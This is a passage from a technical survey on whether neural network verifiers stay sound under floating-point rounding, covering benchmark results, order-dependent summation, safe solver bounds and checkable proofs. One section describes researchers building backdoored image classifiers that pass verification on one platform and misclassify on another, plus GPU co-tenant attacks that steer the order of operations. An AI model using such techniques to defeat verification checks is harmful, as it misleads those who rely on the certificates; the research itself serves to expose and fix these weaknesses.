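When narrowing is not enough, JET splits the widest input interval in half and examines each part. It also runs the network at the midpoint of each part to look for a counterexample. If an undecided part is no more than 10^-6 wide, JET stops splitting it, and the final answer may be "unknown".

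### A test on nine instances

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine of the 100 instances in SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark of networks with one hidden layer. They chose three small, three medium and three large instances and allowed five minutes per instance. They switched off the fast attacks that many verifiers first use to search for counterexamples, so that the comparison would test the proof methods.

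| Verifier | Correct proofs | Correct counterexamples | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU or GPU | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU in sound mode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU or GPU | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the false proofs were on the same two small instances, for which NeuralSAT, Marabou and JET each reported a counterexample. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used attacks and a MILP solver. An attack can prevent a false proof by finding a counterexample first, so the errors may not appear under those settings.

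PyRAT's sound mode timed out on eight instances, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to frequent switching of the CPU's rounding mode. The GPU version, which does no such switching, also timed out on six of the eight. The published results give no running times, so they don't show how much the switching slowed PyRAT down.

JET timed out on every medium and large instance. One likely reason is that it breaks each neuron's sum into small constraints on three variables, so the number of constraints grows quickly with the size of the network. Its intervals may also be too loose. Both of JET's answers in this test were counterexamples, so the test provides no example of a proof that directed rounding made safe.

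Nine instances are too few to estimate how often any of these tools makes mistakes. The comparison also does not separate rounding errors from other errors, because the verifiers use different algorithms and any of them could contain bugs. On one instance, α,β-CROWN gave a false proof on the CPU and "unknown" on the GPU, which could be due to rounding or to a difference between the two versions of the code. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so repeating the test in both with all other settings unchanged would give better evidence about the cause.

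## Do the bounds hold when the order of operations is unknown?

Directed rounding ensures that an interval contains the exact value of a sum. The interval may still exclude the value that a deployed program computes, because the program may add the same numbers in a different order from the verifier.

### A correct interval that misses the program's result

Szász and colleagues demonstrate this with the sum of 1, 1 and 2^53 in double precision, where the numbers just above 2^53 are two apart. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets 2 and then 2^53 + 2. Both results are exact, so its interval has zero width. A program that starts with 2^53 gets a tie at 2^53 + 1, which rounds back to 2^53, and the second 1 disappears in the same way. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, compares the two orders:

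| Order | Program's result | Interval from directed rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, but only the wider one contains both programs' results. Suppose a network's margin is this sum minus 2^53 minus 1. A verifier using the first order computes a margin of exactly 1 and certifies the network, but a program using the second order computes −1.

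Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with directed rounding encloses the exact sum, whatever order the verifier uses. They also prove that it encloses the deployed program's result if the verifier follows the program's order. The example shows that the program's result is not guaranteed to lie within the bounds if the orders differ.

Sorting the terms first doesn't help. Suppose the sum has a fourth term, −2^53. Adding the terms from smallest to largest in absolute value gives 2, then 2^53 + 2, then 2. Adding them from largest to smallest gives 0, 1 and 2. Every step is exact, so both sorted orders give an interval containing only 2. But a program that computes 2^53 + 1 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right returns 0.

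A verifier could in principle find the lowest and highest results over all possible orders, but a sum of just ten terms can be ordered and grouped in more than 34 million ways. Szász and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. Even if they are right, only the tightest possible bounds are hard to compute, and a verifier can be sound with looser bounds that take little computation.

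### Why the usual error terms are not enough

Some tools are already claimed to cover every order. Serre and colleagues say that GPUPoly's bounds contain the results of different execution orders. Their claim relies on the step described earlier, which widens each term by one floating-point number in each direction.

That is enough for the three-term example, because the lower bound on the largest term becomes 2^53 − 1 and the lower bound on the sum drops to 2^53 after rounding. It is not enough with eight ones instead of two. The exact sum is then 2^53 + 8, and a verifier that adds the ones first gets a lower bound of 2^53 + 6. A program that starts with 2^53 loses all eight ones and returns 2^53, which is below that bound.

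Miné's error terms, on which GPUPoly's method is based, have the same limitation. When the verifier adds 8 to 2^53 in the last addition, the terms allow an error of about 2, and they allow almost none for the earlier additions. This is correct for a program that adds in the same order, but a program that starts with 2^53 rounds at that scale eight times, and its errors add up to 8, more than these terms allow.

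### Networks that behave differently on different platforms

Szász and colleagues exploited this weakness by building classifiers that work normally in one environment and misclassify images in another, depending on the precision or the order of operations. The precision test used the backdoored MNIST classifier described earlier.

The accuracy of the order-dependent networks differed between PyTorch and Flux (a machine-learning library for the Julia language), between CPUs and GPUs, and between batch sizes (the number of inputs processed together). A user could therefore check such a network on one machine, or with one batch size, and see nothing wrong.

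Szász and colleagues then tested ten verifier configurations, including DeepPoly and DeepZ, on these networks. All ten failed the precision test and the hardest order test.

These results disprove any general claim of soundness for deployed networks, since a single false certificate is a counterexample. They do not show how often verifiers fail on ordinary networks. The attack requires control of the weights and relies on huge numbers cancelling in a sum, which training would rarely produce.

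### How much real platforms vary

The attack depends on platforms computing the same network differently, which they routinely do. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) tested fixed image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations with the same version of TensorFlow. A single input produced up to 26 different sets of class probabilities.

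On the 64 CPU configurations, repeated runs always gave the same result, but results differed between configurations. The main cause was the width of the processor's vector instructions, which determines how many numbers it handles at once and so how it groups a sum. The number of cores also mattered. Nine processor types produced five different results with two cores but only three with 16 or more, because each core then had too little work to use the widest instructions.

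Schlögl and colleagues found that 39 of 99 GPU outputs varied between repeated runs. TensorFlow times several convolution algorithms before the first run and picks the fastest for each layer, so a brief delay elsewhere in the machine can change the choice. One GPU used six sequences of algorithms in 33 runs and produced four different results.

Changing the precision did not remove the differences. Across 14 CPU configurations, one classifier gave nine different results in single, three in half and four in double precision.

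The predicted class rarely changed for natural images, but an attacker can look for inputs on which platforms disagree. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) studied how to amplify the small differences between the math libraries that carry out a network's calculations. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the work took place, gives the example of an image that a network classifies as a cat with Intel's library and as a dog with Nvidia's.

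The order can also change from run to run even when the algorithm stays the same. Many GPU programs let parallel threads add to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order depends on timing. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues measured the effect on a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs in double precision in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025). They chose an input exactly on the boundary between two classes, where the score should be 0. Over 1,000 repeated runs, the score varied by up to about 0.9 × 10^-9 in either direction. When they simulated the possible orders, it varied by up to about 3 × 10^-9, so the repeated runs had missed most of the range.

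They then moved the input away from the boundary in steps of 10^-12. The orders they tried stopped affecting the class after 700 steps in the real runs, but only after 2,400 in the simulation.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues also showed that another program on the same GPU can influence the order of operations. Their attack runs matrix multiplications in the background and searches for the matrix size that most often produces a chosen class. For the linear classifier, it produced that class in at least 82.7% of runs. This matters for cloud services, where customers may share a GPU.

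They repeated the attack on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as linked research papers. In one test, the average number of correct answers fell from 316 to 303 out of 500. The standard deviation across the 100 trained models was 21 under attack, so this test gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues propose using gradient descent to search for the worst order and treat the result as a worst-case bound. The search is heuristic, though much faster than running the program thousands of times. It can find an order that breaks a certificate but cannot prove that no such order exists.

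### Fixing the order

One remedy is to make the deployed program always add in the same order. Most of the recent work on this concerns language models, because their users want the same answer to the same question. A language-model server groups requests into batches whose size depends on traffic. *LLM-42* explains that GPU routines split a sum differently depending on the size of the problem, so a request's results can depend on the other requests in its batch. These small differences can eventually change the words the model produces.

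*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a solution that Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The company rewrote the main GPU routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of operations. The language model Qwen3-8B then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%.

Later systems aim to reduce the slowdown from determinism. *LLM-42* (2026) enforces determinism only for the requests that require it. It generates text with fast routines, checks it with deterministic ones and rolls back if the results disagree. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its fixed-order routines keep 95–98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard matrix library. That figure covers only matrix multiplication, so it isn't directly comparable with the Thinking Machines Lab figure.

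A fixed order of operations usually applies to only one set-up. According to *DiFR* (2025), batch-invariant routines guarantee identical results only while the model, the software and the type of device stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the server's scheduling and memory management must also be deterministic, because these determine the input to each GPU routine.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, which goes further by making the order of additions independent of the GPU. ReproFuse splits each long sum into segments based only on the sum's length, adds the terms in each segment in sequence, then adds the segment totals in a fixed order. A request gets the same result at any batch size from 1 to 64.

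Reproducibility alone does not make a certificate sound. A program that always computes (2^53 + 1) + 1 is reproducible, but its result lies outside the interval computed for 2^53 + (1 + 1). The verifier has to follow the program's order, so that order must be known.

Library developers often do not document the order of operations. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents FPRev, a tool that infers the order from numerical tests. For example, a test can put a huge number at one position in a sum, its negative at another, and ones everywhere else. Any 1 added to either huge number before the two cancel is lost to rounding, so the result equals the number of ones the program added later. Repeating the test with the huge numbers in different positions reveals how the program groups the additions.

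Even when the order of operations is known, the verifier needs its own matrix routines that follow that order with directed rounding. It also can't freely rearrange formulas, and the certificate holds only for that order.

### Making the order irrelevant

A program can also add numbers so that the order doesn't change the result. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) mentions exact accumulators, which store enough digits to hold the whole sum without rounding. If the program rounds only once, at the end, it gets 2^53 + 2 for every order in the example, and the verifier's interval is correct.

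The same work uses 8-bit integers for the network's multiplications. This normally makes the order of the sums irrelevant, but the program still has to convert the result back using a scale factor. Two deterministic implementations can still disagree because they round this conversion differently. The work proposes making every scale factor a power of two, because multiplying by a power of two changes only a floating-point number's exponent and so normally introduces no rounding error.

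These methods change the deployed program, which someone verifying a network that runs on other people's devices may be unable to do. In that case, the verifier's bounds have to cover every order of operations.

### Error bounds that cover every order

The γ_n bound given earlier already does this. Treating the example as a neuron with three inputs gives an allowance of

γ_3 × (1 + 1 + 2^53),

which is just over 3. The interval around the exact sum is therefore just over 6 wide. All the weights are 1, so the multiplications are exact and only the two additions can introduce errors. Replacing γ_3 with γ_2 reduces the allowance to just over 2 and the width to just over 4. Both intervals contain 2^53 and 2^53 + 2.

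Rump (2011), in *Error Estimation of Floating-Point Summation and Dot Product*, gives a slightly tighter bound for sums that add one term at a time. For n terms, the error is at most

(n − 1)u(|x1| + … + |xn|).

Unlike γ_n, this has no denominator that limits the number of terms. In the example, the allowance is 2 + 2^-51. A verifier that stores the bounds in double precision has to round them outwards, to 2^53 − 1 and 2^53 + 6, so the final width is 7.

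The bound also holds for the larger sums that Szász and colleagues use. With 512 ones, 2^24 and −2^24 in single precision, the real sum is 512 and Rump's formula gives an allowance of about 1,026. The interval is roughly [−514, 1538], which contains both 512 and 0, the result when the ones are lost to rounding. A verifier that widened the neuron's range to this interval would cover both behaviours and could not wrongly certify the network.

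For ordinary networks the allowance is much smaller, because huge numbers do not cancel. Murray's certifier already uses a bound of this kind, and its results show that the effect can range from negligible to substantial. Knowing the order can reduce this effect, as with the pairwise sums described earlier.

A bound that holds for any order of operations still has to use the unit roundoff of the lowest precision in which any permitted platform might calculate, and it does not cover Winograd or Fourier-transform convolutions. Schlögl and colleagues found that GPUs switch between ordinary matrix multiplication and these methods at runtime, so the user has to bound these methods separately or disable them. With its determinism setting on, TensorFlow chooses the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest, but the available algorithms differ between GPUs.

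### FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic

In February 2026, Szász announced an algorithm that handles the non-associativity of floating-point addition, and two verifiers that use it, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. Judging by their names, the first probably uses interval bound propagation and the second symbolic bounds. According to Szász, they are the only verifiers that correctly bound the networks with precision and order backdoors.

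Szász described the work as in preparation for publication, and no paper on it appears to have come out by early December 2026. Without one, it is unclear whether the algorithm uses a γ_n-style bound or something tighter, and whether it covers Winograd convolutions. Correctly bounding the backdoored networks is a limited test of usefulness, since simple order-free bounds can do that too. A harder test would measure how many ordinary images the two verifiers can still certify and how long they take.

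## Can exact arithmetic or checked proofs make solver results trustworthy?

Complete verifiers often call a linear or mixed-integer solver, so careful rounding elsewhere in the program is not enough to guarantee sound results. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the top two tools in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both use Gurobi. α,β-CROWN uses it for some benchmarks, and NeuralSAT uses it to solve its linear programs. Such solvers work in floating point and tolerate small errors, which is how MIPVerify certified inputs that had adversarial examples.

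Jia and Rinard argue that users cannot safely allow for floating-point error by verifying a perturbation limit of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because no floating-point complete verifier has a proven limit on its error. The errors are often tiny. When Tsao and Talbot compared Gurobi with an interval solver on a system of nonlinear equations, three of Gurobi's six values fell outside the guaranteed intervals, by at most about 3 × 10^-14. But that result does not limit the error on other problems, and Jia and Rinard cite a case in which MIPVerify returned NaN ("not a number") for networks with some of their weights removed.

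### Correcting the solver's bound

Branch and bound drops the requirement that some variables be integers and solves the resulting linear program for each case. If the smallest margin in that program is positive, the case can't contain a counterexample, so the verifier discards the case. If the computed margin is slightly too high, the verifier can discard a case that contains a real counterexample.

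Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004) showed in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming* how to compute a bound that is valid however inaccurate the solver is. They were responding to solvers that occasionally gave wrong answers even when all the coefficients and solution values were small integers.

Suppose the linear program is to minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with each variable x_i between l_i and u_i. Along with its solution, a solver returns a multiplier for each constraint, known together as the dual solution y. The multipliers show how to combine the constraints into a lower bound on c·x. They should not be negative, and a program can replace any negative one with zero. Now define the residual

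r = c − Aᵀy,

which is the part of the objective that the combined constraints fail to reproduce. For every x that satisfies the constraints,

c·x = y·(Ax) + r·x ≥ y·b + r·x.

The solver's x plays no part in this. The last term depends on the unknown x, but each x_i lies in a known range, so

c·x ≥ y·b + min(r1l1, r1u1) + … + min(rnln, rnun).

The derivation does not require y to be optimal, so poor multipliers weaken the bound but never make it false. The program treats the stored multipliers as exact numbers, computes r in interval arithmetic and rounds the final sum down.

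In the two-neuron network from the first section, h1 equals x1 + x2, so the margin is x1 + x2 − h2 − 0.5. The linear relaxation has the constraint h2 ≤ 0.75(x1 − x2) + 0.075, or

0.75x1 − 0.75x2 − h2 ≥ −0.075.

The ranges are [0.4, 0.6] for x1, [0.3, 0.5] for x2 and [0, 0.3] for h2. The best multiplier is 1, but suppose the solver returns 0.9:

| Term | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
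| Constraint, y × (−0.075) | −0.075 | −0.0675 |
| Lowest value of the x1 term | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.325 × 0.4 = 0.13 |
| Lowest value of the x2 term | 1.75 × 0.3 = 0.525 | 1.675 × 0.3 = 0.5025 |
| Lowest value of the h2 term | 0 | −0.1 × 0.3 = −0.03 |
| Constant in the margin | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lower bound on the margin | 0.05 | 0.035 |

Even with a 10% error in the multiplier, the bound is positive and the proof succeeds. A program that treated the h2 residual of −0.1 as zero would get 0.065, which is above the relaxation's true minimum of 0.05.

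The correction can be larger when the variables' ranges are wider. If the only known upper bound on h2 were 1,000,000, the same multiplier would give a bound of about −100,000. With a more typical residual of 10^-9, a range that wide would loosen the bound by at most 0.001. Some variables in ordinary optimisation problems have no bounds, and the method can then fail. Steffy and Wolter (2013), in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, found missing bounds in 31 of their 59 test problems. This is less of a problem for network verifiers, which normally compute a range for every neuron anyway. Those ranges must be rigorous, because the "safe" bound can be false if rounding has made one too narrow.

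The code that computes the bound can also be wrong. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found sign errors in two of the formulas published in 2004 (*A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*). They noticed the errors only because their own optimisation software produced contradictory results, and they list more than 30 works that cite the formulas without reporting them. On a small investment problem whose minimum was −18,000, the published scheme gave an invalid lower bound of about −3,023, which is above the minimum. The corrected scheme gave −18,963. Guilbeau and colleagues recommend a simpler formula in interval arithmetic because it leaves less room for sign errors.

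### Solving the problem exactly

A solver can avoid rounding by storing every number as a fraction. This is slow, partly because the numerators and denominators get longer as the solver combines fractions. Exact solvers therefore use floating point for the search and exact arithmetic for the parts that must be right.

For a single linear program, a floating-point solver first finds which constraints hold with equality at the optimum. An exact solver then computes the corresponding point in fractions and checks that it is optimal. According to Steffy and Wolter, QSopt_ex, a solver that works this way, was only moderately slower than floating-point solvers. An exact MILP solver built on it had a much larger slowdown because it repeated the exact calculation for every case in the search.

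Most cases need only a valid bound, and the method of Neumaier and Shcherbina supplies one cheaply if every variable has a reasonable range. For other problems, Steffy and Wolter developed "project-and-shift", which repairs the multipliers so that the residual is exactly zero. At the start of the search, the solver factorises a matrix exactly and finds one valid set of multipliers in which all the important ones are positive. For each case, it then takes two steps:

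- It uses the stored factorisation to find a correction that removes the residual. This can make some multipliers slightly negative.
- It mixes in just enough of the known valid set to remove the negative values. If a corrected multiplier is −0.001 and the valid set has 0.999 in that position, a mixture with 0.1% of the valid set brings it to zero.

The method does the heavy computation once and reuses the result for every case. Its conditions held for 57 of the 59 test problems, whereas only 28 had bounds on every variable.

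Later exact solvers include some of the techniques that make ordinary solvers fast. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) adds two of them to an exact solver. One uses the constraints to narrow the variables' ranges, and the other derives new constraints from cases the solver has ruled out. Both use safe rounding instead of fractions where possible. Together they improved performance by 23% on MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of MILP problems.

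Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing any integer ones. Eifler and Gleixner, in *Safe/Verifiable GMI cuts*, found that adding them in exact form made a few of the exact linear programs drastically slower to solve, so they round the coefficients to fractions with denominators of at most 131,072 and loosen the constraint to compensate. For example, if x/3 + y ≥ 1 and x lies between 0 and 3, replacing 1/3 with 3/10 lowers the left-hand side by at most 0.1, so 0.3x + y ≥ 0.9 is still valid. As with the safe bound, the variable's range limits the error from an inexact coefficient.

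These results come from general optimisation problems. A neural network's constraints differ in that they contain long sums and their weights use full floating-point precision. In 2021, Jia and Rinard doubted that exact solvers would be fast enough for such constraints.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also produce evidence for its answer, so that a user doesn't have to trust the solver. A counterexample is already such evidence, but a claim that none exists needs a proof, which the competition doesn't require. Its 2025 rules put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, so a false "proved" was normally discovered only if another tool produced a valid counterexample.

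For linear constraints, the proof can be a list of multipliers. If the objective is always zero and the safe lower bound given by the multipliers is positive, the constraints have no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution.

A ReLU network needs a tree of such proofs, because each undecided neuron can be on or off. In the two-neuron network, assume that the margin is zero or less, which means h2 ≥ x1 + x2 − 0.5. One split then gives two cases:

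| Case | Constraint on h2 | Combined with the assumption | Known from the input ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron on | h2 ≤ x1 − x2 | x2 ≤ 0.25 | x2 ≥ 0.3 |
| Neuron off | h2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0.7 |

Both cases are contradictory, so the margin is always positive. The proof consists of the split and the multipliers, which are all 1 here. A checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that the constraints in each add up to a contradiction. It doesn't search, so it can be much shorter and simpler than a solver.

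The multipliers can come from floating-point arithmetic even if the checker uses fractions. If the solver gives the ReLU constraint in the first case a multiplier of 0.9 instead of 1, the sum becomes

0.1x1 + 1.9x2 − 0.1h2 ≤ 0.5.

The left-hand side is at least 0.58, so the contradiction remains. With a multiplier of 0.5, the left-hand side would be at least 0.5, which doesn't contradict anything, so the checker would reject the proof. An inaccurate solver can therefore leave a true property unproved, but it can't make a correct checker accept a false one.

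In 2022, Isac and colleagues added proofs based on Farkas' lemma to the verifier Marabou. These proofs are particularly useful for Marabou because, as Tsao and Talbot note, other researchers have raised possible soundness problems with it. Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker for the proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The checker uses exact arithmetic, and the prover helps establish that the checker's code is correct, which guards against mistakes like the sign errors in the 2004 formulas. In 2025, Duong and colleagues extended proof generation to branch-and-bound verifiers.

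MILP solvers can produce similar evidence in a format called VIPR. According to Eifler and Gleixner, a VIPR certificate contains the original problem followed by a list of steps:

- An assumption records a branching decision, such as d = 0 or d = 1 for a ReLU's binary variable.
- An aggregation adds up earlier constraints with stated multipliers.
- A rounding step uses the fact that a variable is an integer. For example, if 2d ≥ 1, then d must be at least 1.
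- An "unsplitting" step removes an assumption once the same conclusion holds in both branches.

Every step refers only to earlier ones, so a checker can work down the list.

The main practical problem is the size of the proof. If a network has 1,000 undecided ReLUs with four constraints each, one case needs up to 4,000 multipliers, or 32 kilobytes in double precision. A search with a million cases could produce 32 gigabytes, although the solver can leave out multipliers that are zero. The checker also has to process every case using exact fractions, while the verifier may have handled thousands at a time on a GPU.

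### What an exact proof leaves out

Jia and Rinard give three reasons why an exact MILP solver does not by itself verify a deployed network. Two of them are that exact solvers are slow and that the verifier must also construct the MILP exactly, including the bounds on every neuron, or the solver will give a correct answer to a slightly wrong problem.

Even the constants in the property can cause this. Take the version of the two-neuron network that is not robust, in which the constant is 0.6. With the fractions 4/10, 1/10 and 6/10, an exact checker finds that

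2 × (4/10 − 1/10) − 6/10 = 0

and rejects any claim that the margin is positive. But if the program that reads the property first rounds these decimals to double precision, the checker finds a smallest margin of about 5.6 × 10^-17 and accepts the proof. The arithmetic is exact and the conclusion is true for the stored constants, but it is false for the property that the user wrote.

The remaining reason is that deployed networks round, while an exact proof applies to a program that runs the network without rounding. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that could run networks this way. A float32 weight has up to 24 significant binary digits, and multiplying two numbers can add their digit counts, so an exact output after ten layers could need 264 digits or more.

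A proof in exact arithmetic about the real-valued network doesn't cover rounding during inference unless the proved statement includes that rounding. This limit also applies when the checker is formally verified, as Murray showed with false certificates from Tobler and colleagues' certifier.

Murray's own theorem includes the rounding error. Its formal proof takes ten standard facts about matrix norms as axioms. However, the certifier Murray ran in the experiments is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified, so it could implement the method incorrectly even though the theorem has been checked.

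### Including rounding in the MILP

A MILP can represent rounding by allowing each computed value to differ from the exact one. Suppose a neuron has weights w1 to wn and its inputs h1 to hn are the outputs of earlier ReLUs. The γ_n bound given earlier limits the difference between the neuron's computed sum ŝ and the exact sum of the products, so the MILP can include the constraints

ŝ ≥ w1h1 + … + wnhn − γ_n(|w1|h1 + … + |wn|hn)

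ŝ ≤ w1h1 + … + wnhn + γ_n(|w1|h1 + … + |wn|hn).

ReLU outputs are never negative, so |wh| equals |w|h and both constraints are linear. They remain linear with an absolute allowance for underflow. The usual ReLU constraints then apply to ŝ instead of the exact sum. In the two-neuron network, an error of up to 0.001 in each hidden neuron would lower the smallest margin from 0.1 to 0.098, not counting any rounding in the output layer.

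*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a verifier of this general type, FMIPVerify. It approximates floating-point arithmetic with intervals of real numbers, replaces the deployed network with one that computes on those intervals, and encodes the interval network as a MILP. The paper reports that FMIPVerify is significantly better than MIPVerify at verifying the robustness of floating-point ReLU networks.

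The networks in those tests were small. According to Murray, they classified MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, and were about a tenth the size of the networks in Murray's own tests. The smallest of Murray's networks has 216,000 parameters. The results therefore don't show whether the approach works on networks as large as those other verifiers handle.

Yang and colleagues call their MILP formulation exact, meaning that it represents the interval network without further approximation. A floating-point solver can still miss a counterexample because of its tolerances, so a verifier that uses one also needs safe bounds or a checked proof.

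Using intervals for rounding errors also makes verification incomplete for the deployed network. The MILP lets each neuron's rounding error take any value within its limits, but in the program the input determines all the errors. The solver may therefore find a "counterexample" that relies on a combination of errors that no input produces. A verifier can run the network on the counterexample's input, but if the output doesn't violate the property, the property remains undecided.

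Jia and Rinard think conservative solving with directed rounding is more feasible than exact solving, and they describe the result as sound and "nearly complete". The error bounds still depend on how the program runs the network, so they ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

Jia and Rinard also propose changing the network so that an exact proof applies to it. Suppose every value entering a layer is a multiple of s0 and every weight is a multiple of s1. Every exact sum is then a multiple of s0s1. If the program's error is always less than half of s0s1, rounding the computed sum to the nearest such multiple recovers the exact sum. A loose error bound is enough, as long as it is below half of s0s1. With s0 and s1 both equal to 1/16, the possible sums are 1/256 apart, or about 0.0039. A program that computes 0.2512 instead of 0.25 gets the right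 answer after rounding, as does any program with an error below 0.0019, whatever order it adds in. The developer has to train or convert the network to use these coarser values, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2021 that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for such networks than for real-valued ones.

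## Can the floating-point code itself be verified?

A software verifier is a program that tries to prove that other code never violates a stated condition, whatever its input. For a network written in C, the verifier can model every rounding in the order the code performs it, so it needs no separate error bound. Another way to get an exact proof is to change the network to compute with whole numbers.

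### From C code to a logical formula

The user writes a short C program that feeds the network arbitrary inputs from the chosen region and calls an error function if the output violates the property. The verifier then tries to prove that the program can never call that function. Unlike an ONNX file, the C code specifies the order of operations.

A common method, bit-blasting, represents each bit in the program as a true-or-false variable and each operation as a formula connecting these variables. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then searches for values that satisfy the formulas but violate the property. If there are none, the property holds with rounding included.

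The formulas usually copy the design of floating-point hardware, as Brain, Schanda and Sun explain in *Building Better Bit-Blasting for Floating-Point Problems* (2019). They split each number into sign, exponent and significand, compute an exact result, round it and pack it back into the standard format. Each of the two inputs to an addition can be any of five kinds of value, including infinity and "not a number", and there are five rounding modes, so a single addition has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations.

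A verifier can also over-approximate an operation by allowing more results than the program can produce, for example everything in an interval. This is faster and still gives valid proofs, but it can cause false alarms. According to Brain and colleagues, interval methods work well on large but easy problems, but poorly when the relations between variables are complex. Other tools search for a violation by numerical optimisation. One is StageSAT, which Zhang, Fu and Ravindran present in *Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization*. Brain and colleagues warned that earlier tools of this kind often can't show that no violation exists, which a proof requires.

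### The size of one multiply-add

Computing the C expression w*x + b in float32 requires multiplying two significands of 24 binary digits each. The simplest method is long multiplication. It pairs every digit of one significand with every digit of the other, which gives 576 pairs, then adds up the 24 resulting rows.

SAT solvers work on clauses, which are lists of conditions of which at least one must hold. Stating that a digit z is 1 exactly when the digits a and b are both 1 takes three clauses: "not z, or a", "not z, or b", and "z, or not a, or not b". In *Further Steps Down The Wrong Path* (2021), Brain puts the cost of addition at 14 clauses per digit. Multiplying two n-digit significands therefore takes

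3n² + 14n(n − 1) clauses.

| Format | Digits in the significand | Clauses to add two significands | Clauses to multiply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 112 | 976 |
| float16 | 11 | 154 | 1,903 |
| float32 | 24 | 336 | 9,456 |
| float64 | 53 | 742 | 47,011 |

The multiply-add also needs formulas for aligning the product with b, rounding twice and handling special values.

In a trained network the weights are constants, so the rows for their zero digits disappear. If 12 of a weight's 24 digits are ones, 11 additions remain, which take 3,696 clauses. At that rate, a layer with 784 inputs and 100 neurons still needs about 290 million clauses for its multiplications alone. Brain describes ways to save more, such as computing 127x as 128x − x, which replaces six additions with one subtraction.

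Besides being large, formulas for multiplication are hard for a solver to draw deductions from. Ideally, whenever some digits of a multiplication are known, the solver would immediately deduce every other digit that follows from them. Brain points out that a small formula that allowed this would also provide a fast way to factor large numbers, so such a formula probably doesn't exist.

### NeuroCodeBench 2.0

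*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (October 2025) tested eight software verifiers on neural network code. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 tasks, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property being checked holds in 450 tasks and fails in the other 462.

The researchers established most of the correct answers by testing every possible 32-bit input, by building networks whose behaviour they knew in advance, or by running counterexamples. For 125 of the true properties, they had to rely on real-valued verifiers, which could be wrong about the C code. CBMC was the only tool that gave any answers on the two groups of tasks containing these properties, and all of its answers there matched the expected ones.

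Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per task and used the settings its developers had chosen for the 2024 software verification competition:

| Verifier | Correct proofs | Correct violations | False proofs | False alarms | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |
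| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly. Among the tools that made no errors, ESBMC had the most correct answers. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, but they say they did not change it for the study.

Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms, in which the tool reported a violation that doesn't exist. Users can check CBMC's alarms because it gives the input behind each one, but Pinaka doesn't give these inputs. The other ten wrong answers were false proofs, which are harder to detect. All ten came from PeSCo, on networks that encode logical formulas using only ReLU.

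The tools' success depended heavily on the size of the task. The average tool solved 42% of the tasks on single layers with 2 to 10 inputs, but less than 10% of those in each category of whole networks. On the networks that encode logical formulas, ESBMC solved every task with 5 inputs, four of the tasks with 8 inputs and none of the larger ones. Real-valued verifiers, by comparison, can handle some networks with more than a million neurons.

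### Models of the mathematical library

Many false alarms came from functions such as tanh and the exponential. The C99 standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation, so a verifier can't determine exactly what tanh returns from the call alone. CBMC usually assumes the result could be any floating-point number, sometimes within a plausible range. It can then raise a false alarm based on a case in which tanh(1) is smaller than tanh(0).

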